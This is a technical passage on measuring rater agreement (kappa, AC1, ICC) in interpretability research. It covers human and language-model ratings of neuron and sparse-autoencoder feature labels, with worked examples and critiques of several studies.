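The general formula for alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same input and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset. For unordered categories, a disagreement counts as 1. For numbers, it is the squared difference. Alpha suits crowdsourcing, where different workers rate different images. On a large set of yes-or-no ratings, it is almost identical to Fleiss's kappa.

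Ordered categories, such as a plausibility rating from 1 to 5, need a version of kappa that treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement. Weighted kappa is $1 - \sum w_{jk}O_{jk} / \sum w_{jk}E_{jk}$, where $O_{jk}$ is the share of inputs rated $j$ by one rater and $k$ by the other, and $E_{jk}$ is the share expected by chance. With quadratic weights, $w_{jk} = (j-k)^2$, so a disagreement between 5 and 4 has weight 1 and one between 5 and 1 has weight 16.

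### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, such as ratings of a unit's interpretability from 0 to 100, researchers can use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It compares variances and has no separate term for chance. Suppose the same raters score every unit. The scores vary because units differ (variance $\sigma^2_u$), because some raters are more generous than others ($\sigma^2_r$), and because of everything else, including one rater's particular dislike of one unit ($\sigma^2_e$). The reliability of a single rating, and of the average of $k$ raters, is then

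$$\mathrm{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_u}{\sigma^2_u + \sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_e}, \qquad \mathrm{ICC}(2,k) = \frac{\sigma^2_u}{\sigma^2_u + (\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_e)/k}$$

These versions measure absolute agreement. If one rater always scores 20 points lower than another, the ICC falls, even though both put the units in the same order. A researcher who needs only the order can use the consistency version, which leaves out $\sigma^2_r$.

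The ICC of an average rating can be high even when individual raters agree poorly. In *SpiderNets*, Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues (2025) trained image networks to predict how frightening people find photographs of spiders. They used ICC(2,k) on ratings from 74 people to estimate that any model could explain at most about 97% of the variance. But an average of 74 ratings has an ICC of 0.97 even if a single rating has an ICC of only 0.30. With three raters per image, the ICC of the average would be 0.56. Interpretability studies usually have closer to three raters than 74, so the ICC of an average is informative only if the number of raters is also reported.

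### Two fairly careful raters and a rare concept

Suppose two raters look at 10,000 images, and each gives the wrong answer 13% of the time, independently of the other. The concept occurs in 1% of the images.

| | Second rater: present | Second rater: absent |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: present | 243 | 1,131 |
| First rater: absent | 1,131 | 7,495 |

The raters agree on 7,738 images, or 77%. But each rater calls 1,374 images "present", and only 87 of those show the concept. The other 1,287 are mistakes, made on 13% of the 9,900 images without the concept.

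Since each rater says "present" 13.7% of the time, Cohen's chance agreement is $0.137^2 + 0.863^2 = 0.763$. Kappa is then $(0.774 - 0.763)/(1 - 0.763)$, or about 0.05. Gwet's chance agreement is $2 \times 0.137 \times 0.863 = 0.237$, which gives an AC1 of 0.70. The next table compares this case with one where the concept occurs in half the images.

| Measure | Concept in 1% of images | Concept in 50% of images |
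|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 77% | 77% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| "Present" ratings that are correct | 6% | 87% |
| Correlation of one rater's answers with the truth | 0.21 | 0.74 |

The last row matters most for labels. If the concept is rare, one rater's errors alone would give low scores to a unit that is active on exactly the right images, always at the same strength. Its correlation with the rater's answers would be only 0.21, and its IoU would be 87/1,387, or 0.06, barely above the pass mark in Network Dissection.

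The low kappa here indicates a problem that AC1 does not, but a low kappa can result from either bad raters or a rare concept. Two raters who are close to guessing, wrong 39% of the time on a concept that occurs in half of the images, also get a kappa of 0.05.

AC1 has a worse weakness for this purpose. When one answer dominates, its estimate of chance agreement is close to zero, so nearly all of the agreement counts as real. If two raters never look at the images and each say "present" at random 1% of the time, they agree on 98% of images, and their kappa is 0 but their AC1 is 0.98.

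AC1 and kappa can rank groups of raters in opposite orders. Karne needed accurate paraphrases to study labels across languages, and had two native speakers per language check them. Their agreement, measured with AC1, was 0.87 for Russian and 0.63 for Serbian. The Russian speakers rejected few sentences, while the Serbian speakers rejected about 29%. If each speaker rejected sentences at the overall rate for the language, these AC1 values correspond to kappas of roughly 0.36 for Russian and 0.48 for Serbian. So the Serbian speakers agreed more about which sentences were bad, even though they agreed less often overall.

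No formula can avoid this problem, because one number can't fully describe how two raters agree when they choose between two answers. In the rare-concept example, when one rater says "present", the other agrees 18% of the time, and when one says "absent", the other agrees 87% of the time. Any single coefficient mixes these two percentages, with weights that depend on how common the concept is. A researcher can instead report both percentages, along with the share of "present" answers. Measuring how many answers are wrong still requires a set of inputs whose correct answers are already known.

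### Crowd workers on ten known neurons

*Beyond Top Activations* includes such a test. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues took ten neurons from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and had nine Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate each of 600 images per neuron. Workers saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones that contained a given concept. The concepts were ImageNet classes, so the researchers could check the answers against the dataset's own labels. Workers were wrong about 23% of the time. The first version of the study, from 2025, used 300 images per neuron and put the error rate at 13%, the figure in the example above.

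At 23%, only 3% of a worker's "present" answers in the rare-concept example would be correct, and a perfect unit's correlation with those answers would fall to 0.13.

The workers' Fleiss's kappa was 0.395. When three of the researchers rated 150 samples each for the same neurons, their kappa was 0.774. If the researchers' errors were independent and equally likely on every image, each researcher would have been wrong at most 6% of the time. The workers therefore probably made some of their mistakes through carelessness, even though each had over 10,000 approved tasks on the platform and an approval rate above 98%.

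The crowd's kappa is also higher than expected from an error rate of 23%. If every rater is wrong 23% of the time on every image, independently, kappa can't exceed $(1 - 2 \times 0.23)^2 = 0.29$, however common the concept is. So either the workers made many more misses than false alarms (or the reverse), or they tended to make errors on the same images.

Oikarinen and colleagues tried a model in which each image has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The distribution that best fitted the crowd's answers has an average error rate of 23%, but allows a kappa of up to 0.46. It also implies that about one in eight image-concept pairs would mislead most workers. For those pairs, adding raters makes a majority vote less accurate. ImageNet may be wrong and the workers right on some of them, since Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that its labels contain errors and ambiguities.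 They chose the classes they considered least ambiguous, but could not avoid the problem entirely.

In the main study, where workers rated real labels of hidden neurons, kappa dropped to 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The researchers attribute the low agreement to careless answers, ambiguous tasks and bad labels. For example, one labelling method sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't look for in a photograph. The lower figure for the transformer doesn't prove that its labels were harder to rate, because kappa also falls if the concepts appear in fewer of the images shown.

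### Choosing images and pooling answers

Having people check one label of one neuron against all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheap, but it may include few or no images that show the concept. If 1% of images show it, a random sample of 180 contains fewer than two on average, and 16% of such samples contain none.

Oikarinen and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which selects informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. They score labels by correlation, the average over all images of the product $\bar a_i \bar c_i$. Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ says whether the concept is there, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best sampling probability is proportional to the size of that product. Nobody knows $\bar c_i$ before the study,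 so they estimate it with SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, measures how well a text matches an image. The probability of showing image $x$ is

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\mathrm{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

where $p$ gives every image the same chance. Each answer then counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$. An image that SigLIP considers uninformative still has a fifth of its ordinary chance of being shown, so no weight can exceed 5.

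With this correction, the expected score does not depend on SigLIP's predictions, but its precision does. For neurons whose concept SigLIP detects almost perfectly, 180 images chosen using SigLIP gave an average correlation error of 0.09, against 0.68 for random sampling. For neurons whose concept it hardly detects, the errors were 0.268 and 0.271, so using SigLIP neither helped nor hurt much. Sampling by the neuron's activations alone, which needs no second model, was less efficient than using SigLIP but much better than random sampling.

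The second technique combines several workers' answers. A majority vote treats two "present" answers out of three as a definite yes. That is a mistake for a rare concept, because two wrong answers may be more likely than an image that really shows it. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead. If $\pi$ is the probability that the concept is present before anyone looks, $\eta$ the error rate, and $s$ the number of "present" answers out of $m$, the probability after the ratings is

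$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi L^{2s-m}}{\pi L^{2s-m} + 1 - \pi}, \qquad L = \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

At an error rate of 23%, $L$ is about 3.3, so each "present" answer multiplies the odds by 3.3 and each "absent" answer divides them by the same amount.

| "Present" answers out of three | Majority vote | Bayes, starting at 5% | Bayes, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
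| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The starting probability can be the same for every image (the researchers use 5%), or it can come from SigLIP's estimate for each image. In the second case, SigLIP's estimate affects the score and can outweigh one worker's mark. In the table, an image with a SigLIP estimate of 50% that one worker out of three marks "present" ends up at 0.23, while an image with an estimate of 5% that two workers mark "present" ends up at 0.15.

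Together, the two techniques cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 40. Oikarinen and colleagues chose 180 images per neuron and three workers per image, at $2.16 per label. They expected a correlation error of about 25% with the fixed starting probability and 20% with SigLIP's. In the first version, they had used 90 images and two workers, at $0.72 per label, and expected errors of only 16% and 12%. The expected errors are larger in the new design even though it collects three times as many answers, probably because the workers turned out to be much less accurate than the researchers had first assumed.

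### Ranking five labelling methods

Oikarinen and colleagues then compared five methods on 100 random neurons from each of the two networks. CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Linear Explanations can label a neuron with a single concept, while DnD and MAIA use language models to write the label. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. Its weights are fitted to the whole range of activations, and this study's version finds the concepts with SigLIP.

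The table gives each method's average correlation and its standard error. The automated column uses only SigLIP to label which images show the concept. The other two columns use the workers' answers, pooled with a starting probability that is either fixed or taken from SigLIP.

| Network and method | Automated | Workers, fixed start | Workers, SigLIP start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | |
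| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 0.180 ± 0.008 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.102 ± 0.009 | 0.136 ± 0.008 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.147 ± 0.005 |
| DnD | 0.153 | 0.101 ± 0.008 | 0.118 ± 0.007 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.088 ± 0.010 | 0.099 ± 0.008 |
| **ViT-B/16** | | | |
| Linear Explanations | 0.297 | 0.102 ± 0.012 | 0.245 ± 0.021 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.093 ± 0.014 | 0.157 ± 0.017 |
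| MAIA | 0.150 | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.126 ± 0.017 |
| INVERT | 0.134 | 0.064 ± 0.014 | 0.117 ± 0.020 |
| DnD | 0.105 | 0.069 ± 0.013 | 0.090 ± 0.015 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column, as it did in every comparison in the 2025 version, although the scores were different. With the fixed start, its score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.178 in the 2025 version to 0.126 in the final one. Its first place is therefore more stable than its score, but the two versions are not fully independent because they compare the same methods on the same layers.

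The order of the other methods is much less certain. On ViT-B/16 with the fixed start, MAIA, INVERT and DnD are all within about one standard error of each other. Even Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is uncertain when only the workers' answers count (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT-B/16). With the SigLIP start, these p-values drop to 0.002 and 0.004. The researchers used a test for two separate samples, although every method labelled the same 100 neurons. A paired test would account for some neurons being harder to label than others, and might settle the question without SigLIP.

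The first version concluded that the automated and human rankings matched, and took this as evidence that SigLIP's scores are reliable. In the final results, the match depends on using SigLIP to set the starting probabilities for the human ranking. On ViT-B/16, the workers' answers put MAIA last when the starting probabilities are fixed, while the automated score puts it third. With SigLIP's starting probabilities, MAIA moves up to third, and the order of all five methods matches the automated one. The automated score and the starting probabilities come from two sizes of the same model, so they probably share many of the same mistakes. This match is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with SigLIP.

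On ViT-B/16, the SigLIP start multiplies the score of Linear Explanations by 2.4 and MAIA's score by 2.3, so SigLIP's influence doesn't simply favour the method that also uses it to find labels. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the pooling with a newer version, SigLIP 2, and got very similar results. This rules out a quirk of one model, though the whole SigLIP family could still share a bias.

SigLIP's accuracy is still a good reason to use it. Measured against ImageNet's labels, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human answers per label, more than the 540 the study collected. Combining SigLIP's estimates with the workers' answers was most accurate for between 100 and 1,000 answers, and people alone were better only above that. But SigLIP recognises ImageNet classes well, so its advantage may be smaller for a label such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", which MAIA gave to one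 neuron. The SigLIP column is more precise but less independent than the workers-only column, so a reader needs both.

The human study also can't show whether SigLIP undervalues low-scoring methods such as Network Dissection. The researchers used SigLIP's scores to choose which methods to show to people, so workers never rated the low scorers.

Linear Explanations also did best in a test that used no raters. For each class in another dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name and measured how well that neuron detected the class. Neurons chosen using Linear Explanations labels had an average AUC of 0.787 on CIFAR-10, against 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.697 for DnD. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was only 0.001.

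All the scores are low. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to the labels and the networks, since even the best method averages only about 0.2. But noisy ratings also lower a correlation, as the rare-concept example shows. On the same layer of ViT-B/16, Linear Explanations scores 0.102 with the workers' answers and 0.297 with SigLIP's. Some of that gap must come from who judged the images, so the human scores are a poor measure of how well the labels fit in absolute terms.

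### Human ratings of SAE features

For SAE features, researchers usually ask raters to look at examples that activate the feature and decide whether it has a clear meaning, rather than to mark where a concept occurs. Two raters can both answer "yes" with different meanings in mind, so agreement on this question doesn't guarantee agreement on the label.

Most of these studies spread their raters over as many features as possible. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had five raters judge 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and seven judge 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" without knowing which SAE a feature came from. Each Pythia rater judged 30 features, one from every SAE. No feature had a second rater, so nobody can calculate agreement from these ratings.

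This design is reasonable for comparing two kinds of SAE, because each rater judged equally many features from the new kind and the old, so a generous rater raised both averages. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular feature is interpretable, because only one person judged each feature, and people differ in how readily they see patterns, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did. Giving 30 of the 150 features a second rater would have added only 20% to the work and allowed at least a rough estimate of kappa.

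*Jumping Ahead* (2024) uses a similar design to compare three kinds of SAE. Five raters each judged a feature from every SAE, in random order, and found the three kinds about equally interpretable. They saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, but the feature was active in all of them, so these examples test only recall, as top examples do. The paper's description of the study gives no agreement figure. Without one, it's hard to tell whether the three kinds of SAE are equally interpretable or the ratings are too noisy to separate them.

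In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two researchers inspected 30 features per SAE between them, using each feature's top 20 examples and its direct effects on the model's output. The paper reports no agreement figure, and if the two divided the features or discussed them, their ratings were not independent. The paper acknowledges that raters may be overconfident about a feature with several meanings, or may miss an abstract feature that is hard to spot in a list of examples.

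In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowd workers rated the interpretability of neurons and SAE features from 0 to 100. Neurons that took part in a grammar task averaged 30, randomly chosen SAE features 53, and SAE features that took part in the grammar task 62. Features involved in guessing a person's profession from a biography averaged 82. These scores are well suited to an ICC, but the paper reports only averages and no measure of agreement. It acknowledges that the choice of annotators influenced the results and that ratings from a random sample of people would probably vary more. The gap between neurons and SAE features is large enough to remain even if the ratings are quite noisy. The gap of about nine points between random features and those from the grammar task is more doubtful.

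*From Input to Output* (2026) reports how well two human raters agreed on an AI agent's interpretations of SAE features. Each interpretation explains both what activates the feature and what the feature does to the model's output. The raters, both researchers with experience of SAEs, rated the plausibility of the interpretations for 40 features without seeing each other's ratings or the system's own scores. Their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.841 on the full rating scale. When ratings of 4 or higher counted as a pass and lower ratings as a fail, they agreed on 92.5% of features, with a kappa of 0.826.

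These are the highest figures among the studies here, and they suggest that experienced raters can agree well on whether an interpretation is plausible. But they are rather imprecise. The raters disagreed on three of 40 features (92.5% agreement), and an approximate 95% interval for the pass-or-fail kappa runs from about 0.64 to 1. The two raters also share a specialism, so their agreement is weak evidence of how other readers would judge the same interpretations.

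The same two people agreed much less when they assigned each feature a relation label. They chose the same label for 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.576. The difference between the two tasks is about as large in percent agreement as in kappa, but for partly different reasons. The published figures imply that chance would produce 57% agreement on pass or fail and only 29% on the relation label. Reliability therefore depends on the question as well as the people answering it, and a good kappa for plausibility doesn't show that the other judgements in the same study are reliable.

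A human study can also collect several people's answers without reporting how well they agree. For *C²R* (2026), a method of training SAEs, three annotators each made 450 predictions about whether features would be active, to check the predictions of a language model, GPT-5-mini. The model matched the annotators' predictions 97.3% of the time, and scores based on the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.74. The account of the study doesn't include how often the annotators matched one another. If they matched 99% of the time, the model is a slightly worse rater than a person, but at 95% it agrees with people better than they agree among themselves. Like any percent agreement, the match rate also depends on how often the features were active. If nearly all the correct predictions were "inactive", a model that always predicted "inactive" would match the annotators almost as well.

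## Language models as labellers and scorers

Researchers now use language models for most labelling of SAE features. One model writes the label, and a second, the scorer, uses it to predict where the feature will be active. The score depends on both models, their instructions and the texts they read, as well as the feature.

### The automated procedure

Steven Bills and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023, using GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* adapts it to SAE features in four steps:

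1. Run the network on a large body of text, here 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active.
2. Pick 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, mark the active tokens, and list how strongly each one activates the feature.
3. Ask a labelling model, here Llama 3.1 70B, to describe briefly what the passages have in common.
4. Give the scorer the label and a new set of passages, and compare its predictions with the recorded activations.

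The researchers estimate that labelling a million features this way costs $200. Short passages keep the cost down, but the labeller can't detect a pattern that extends over a whole page.

The table shows four scores for the last step, which van der Ben and colleagues compared.

| Score | What the scorer sees with the label | What it returns | How the score is calculated | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
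| Simulation | Passages | A predicted activation for each token | Correlation with the real activations | 0 |
| Detection | Passages, half of which activate the unit | Yes or no for each passage | Share of correct answers | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Passages with marked tokens, half of them marked wrongly | Whether the marks fit the label | Share of correct answers | 0.5 |
| Purity | Passages | A rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly each shows the concept | Average precision | Roughly the share of passages that show the concept |

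Bills and colleagues used simulation, which is the most demanding of the four methods because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. It is also the most expensive, and simulating 100,000 features token by token with Llama 70B would cost about $18,700, compared with $588 for detection.

To calculate purity, a researcher discards the passages rated 1 and sorts the rest by activation, strongest first. At each passage that shows the concept, they compute the share of passages up to and including that one that show it, then average these shares. If every passage shows the concept, purity is 1 whatever the unit does, so the label "English text" would get a perfect score for any unit in an English dataset. Purity has the same weakness as recall, and the score expected by chance depends on the label, so a researcher should also report the share of passages that showed the concept.

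Chance levels also need to be measured. Labels for an SAE with random weights get a median detection score of 0.54, slightly higher than random labels get, so a score just above 0.5 is not evidence that training produced a meaningful feature.

### A small detection example

One feature in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* is active on "buffer", but also on "buff" and "Buffy". A labeller that saw only the strongest activating examples described the feature as something that separates or protects. Suppose a scorer tests a rival label and a short version of this one on eight passages.

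| Passage | Feature active? | "Something that separates or protects" | "Words containing 'buff'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a buffer zone along the border" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "add the buffer solution slowly" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "a lifelong film buff" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "a new episode of Buffy" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "savings are a cushion against bad luck" | No | Yes | No |
| "the train leaves at noon" | No | No | No |
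| "boil the rice for ten minutes" | No | No | No |
| "she plays the violin" | No | No | No |

The first label is right on five of the eight passages, for a score of 0.63, and the second is right on all eight. The first label would have scored 0.88 if all four activating passages had been about buffers, or 0.75 if a random passage had replaced the one about savings.

In the real test, the label from the strongest examples scored 0.74, and the label from examples across the whole range of activation scored 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food that scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. The small average gain from sampling the whole range, mentioned earlier, therefore includes large gains and large losses for individual features.

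Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random passages seldom include near misses, where the feature's usual word appears in a different context. A high detection score therefore can't show whether the feature responds to the word in general or only in its usual context.

Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages also hides the false-alarm problem that the butterfly unit illustrated. A label that matches every active passage and 5% of the inactive ones scores 0.975, even if the feature is so rare that nearly all the label's matches in ordinary text are false alarms.

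### Labels that pass one test and fail another

A label can do well on one score and badly on another because the tasks differ. One feature, labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" with a note about formal tone, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When the word "is" was marked in a sentence, the scorer could tell that it fitted the label. Without marks, the scorer had to decide which sentences activate the feature, and nearly any sentence could fit that description. A feature for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because simulation also requires the scorer to predict which part of the address is active.

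Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores. The ranking of labels therefore depends partly on the scoring method, even when the features, labels and scorer stay the same.

All four scores test a label against the network's inputs, but some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One such feature makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs, and its detection score was 0.6. A low score may therefore mean that the labeller described a feature's inputs when it should have described its effect on the output. Jing Huang and colleagues had already found in 2023 that automated scores were a poor guide to what happens when researchers intervene on a neuron.

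### The labelling model and its prompt

Larger labelling models generally write better labels, but the gains seem to level off. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to labels written by a person. The researchers had tuned their prompt for Llama, so Claude might have done better with a prompt tuned for it. These models are now old, and a current model might find patterns they missed.

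Changes to the prompt had even smaller effects on the median. Leaving out the activation strengths lowered the detection score from 0.74 to 0.73, and so did asking the model to reason step by step. Van der Ben and colleagues report that FADE also found effects from the prompt and from including worked examples in it. In their own tests, limiting labels to ten words lowered simulation scores for features from Apertus-8B but had little effect on scores for features from the smaller Pythia-160M.

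Two labellers can have similar average scores even when their labels score highest on different features. Van der Ben and colleagues had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini label the same features, with Gemini Flash as the scorer for both. On Pythia, the average detection scores were 0.643 and 0.637. The ICC between the two sets of scores was 0.75, which is fairly good, but the published overlap implies that the two lists of the ten highest-scoring features shared only one.

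Ties probably explain much of this. Each detection score comes from up to ten activating passages and ten others, so it usually moves in steps of 0.05. Most features score within a step or two of the average. Many features must therefore tie near the top, and small changes decide which ones make the list. A researcher who wants to pick the best ten features needs more passages per feature, whichever labeller they use.

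### Contrastive examples

A labeller given only activating examples can describe something that often appears with the real concept instead of the concept itself. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image unit that responds to spider webs. Nearly all its top images also show a spider, and several labelling methods call it a spider unit.

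To fix this, they add contrastive examples, which look similar to the activating ones but hardly activate the unit. For each top image, they use CLIP to find the most similar image with below-average activation. In this case, these showed spiders and insects without webs. They then ask a vision-language model what appears in the first set but not in the second.

They tested this on the 200 most active SAE features of an image model, with three labels for each. On average, the 600 labels included 529 distinct ones with contrastive examples and 390 without. Variety alone doesn't show that the labels are better, but the correlation between labels and activations also rose for all but one of the labelling models, by over 18% for one of the largest.

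Bouanani and colleagues also use the contrast when they choose a label from a list. CLIP represents each image as a vector $\phi(x)$ of length 1. From the vector of an activating image $x^+$ they subtract the part it shares with its contrastive partner $x^-$:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle\phi(x^+),\phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

The angle brackets denote the similarity of the two vectors, and $\gamma$ sets how much to remove. The method averages the results over a unit's top images, weighting stronger activations more heavily, and picks the label whose CLIP vector matches best. For the spider unit, that label is "spider web".

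The subtraction can also remove the concept itself. One unit responds to elephants, and its contrastive images show other animals in similar places. Its label was "African elephant" with $\gamma = 0.5$ but "elephant tree", a kind of plant, with $\gamma = 1$. The risk is greater when all the images look alike. In photographs of skin lesions, the activating and contrastive sets had an average similarity of 0.96. For a single pair with that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only 28% as long as the original, so small irrelevant differences can determine the label.

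The benefit of contrast depends on the stage at which it is used. Bouanani and colleagues added generated labels to a standard list of candidates and scored labels using synthetic images of each one. The score rose by 8% with labels written without contrast and by 10% with labels written with it, so most of the gain came from adding generated labels of either kind.

For language models, *Group-SAE* (2024) gives the labeller ten activating passages and ten random ones. Random passages are a much weaker contrast because few of them are close to the concept, which also makes detection easy.

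### Wording, the scorer and randomness

To measure the effect of wording, van der Ben and colleagues had a model rewrite each label three times without changing its meaning, then scored all four versions on the same passages. Detection scores were stable across versions, with an ICC of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus, but fuzzing scores had ICCs of only 0.24 and 0.27. They conclude that fuzzing scores depend on surface wording and advise against relying on them alone.

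The data from van der Ben and colleagues support a less general conclusion. Their average fuzzing scores were between about 0.51 and 0.57, hardly above chance. If nearly every feature scores close to 0.5, there are few stable differences between features, and the ICC will be low whether or not the wording affects the scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* used 200 passages per feature and reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76. The problem may therefore lie in how van der Ben and colleagues set up the test.

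A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't score an unchanged label twice on the same passages, so their comparison of wordings mixes the effect of wording with randomness in the scorer. This hardly matters for detection, where the two together are small, but either one could explain the low ICC for fuzzing. Scoring each original label three or four times would separate them and take about as much compute as scoring the rewritten labels.

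As scorers, Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar ranges of detection and fuzzing scores for the same labels, but Claude gave higher simulation scores on average. Smaller scorers gave lower scores even on the easier tasks. Simulation scores from different scorers therefore can't be compared directly. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single scorer throughout, so their results don't include variation between scorers.

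### Comparing labels written in free text

When two labellers choose from the same list, a researcher can count how often they agree. Exact matching is nearly useless for free-text labels, because it would treat "algebraic equations" and "equations in algebra" as different labels. It works only if the researcher first sorts the labels into a fixed set of categories, and the result then depends on those categories.

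Embedding similarity is a looser measure of agreement. An embedding model turns each label into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how close the labels are in meaning. Van der Ben and colleagues report high similarity under every condition they tested. On Pythia, similarity averaged 0.84 between labels from different corpora, 0.85 between the two labellers and 0.94 between rewritten versions of the same label. They conclude that labels can stay similar while scores vary.

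But one of their examples suggests that 0.84 is not high on this scale. A feature in Apertus got a different label from each of the four corpora: titles and headings, the ends of phrases, the passive voice, and assembly code. These labels have almost nothing in common, but their average similarity was 0.81. If that is typical of unrelated labels, the usable scale starts at about 0.81, and the two labellers' average of 0.85 is only about a fifth of the way from unrelated to identical. Researchers should therefore report the similarity between labels of randomly paired features as a baseline.

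Embeddings can also miss small differences that matter. "Spider" and "spider web" are close in meaning, but they predict activity on different images. For one Pythia feature, the labels described bacteria and infections on three corpora and computer viruses on the fourth, but their average similarity was 0.86. A reader might count these as one broad concept or two.

A language model can judge such cases if the researcher asks it a specific question, such as whether one label is narrower than the other. The answer is more informative than a single similarity value, but it depends on how the model interprets "the same concept" and how strictly the prompt defines it.

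The most direct way to compare two labels is to have a scorer use each one to predict activations on the same passages, then measure how well the predictions agree. In the "buffer" example, the scorer picks out three passages using the first label and four using the second. Two passages appear in both sets, so the Jaccard index is 2/5, or 0.4. On random passages, the scorer would nearly always predict "inactive" for any two rare concepts, so percent agreement would be very high whether or not the labels matched. The test set therefore needs passages that the scorer picks out using at least one of the labels. Randomness in the scorer also lowers agreement, so the researcher should compare the agreement between the two labels with the agreement between two runs of the same label.

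Comparing predictions is different from comparing scores, because the same label can get very different scores. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a feature that got the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", in three of five draws. Its simulation scores in those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The label's wording can't have caused these differences, but the passages changed between draws. The prompt also asked for one number per passage instead of one per token. If a score is based on only ten such numbers, chance alone gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.33.

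The average simulation score over all features on Pythia ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and the same two draws gave the lowest and highest averages on Apertus. If chance affected each feature independently, its effects would largely cancel out over hundreds of features, so something else must also have changed between draws. A more likely cause is a choice that affected all features in a draw at once, such as a random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list of examples.

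### Agreement at chance level

Two methods can also agree because neither works. In a small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 40 SAE features from Gemma 3 27B in two main ways. One used each feature's top five text examples, and the other used descriptions of the network's activations on such examples, written by one of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. A newer Claude model then scored the labels on the next ten examples for each feature, mixed with examples from other features. Both methods had average detection and fuzzing scores close to chance.

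A test on which everything scores 0.5 can't separate good labels from bad ones, so this result is no evidence that the two kinds of input are equally good. The labels may have been bad. For one feature, the top three examples were about the online shop Redbubble, while lower ones included software release notes and an article about a bandit. The features also came from a late layer, so some may be easier to describe by their effect on the output. Alternatively, the scoring may have gone wrong. Including a few features with obvious labels would have helped to identify the problem, because a working test should give those labels high scores.

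### Shared errors and human reference sets

Two language models that agree on a label may be making the same mistake, because most models learn from much the same web text and some learn from each other's output. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the label than agreement between independent raters.

Suppose two scorers each judge 80% of passages correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of passages, and 94% of those shared answers are correct. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every passage, but only 80% of their answers are correct. Shared answers can therefore be less reliable when agreement is higher, and a researcher can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the scorers' errors are independent or shared.

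The risk is greatest when the same model writes the labels and scores them, as Gemini 2.0 Flash does in *Group-SAE*. Suppose a model uses "formal text" mainly for legal and academic writing. When it scores that label, it will apply the same meaning and predict the activations well, while a person who takes the label to include business letters will not. The score then measures how well the model predicts activations from its own descriptions. In the image test by Dravid and colleagues, GPT-5.4 still had the original 20 images in its context when it made its predictions, so its success doesn't show that the written description alone was enough.

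Van der Ben and colleagues raise the same concern about their test of wording, because Gemini Flash both rewrote and scored the labels. They repeated the test on Pythia with GPT-4o mini rewriting the labels. The ICC fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity and from 0.86 to 0.80 for simulation, but rose slightly for detection and fuzzing. The confidence intervals overlap for all four scores, so using one model for both tasks may have inflated the purity result, but it doesn't explain the general stability of detection.

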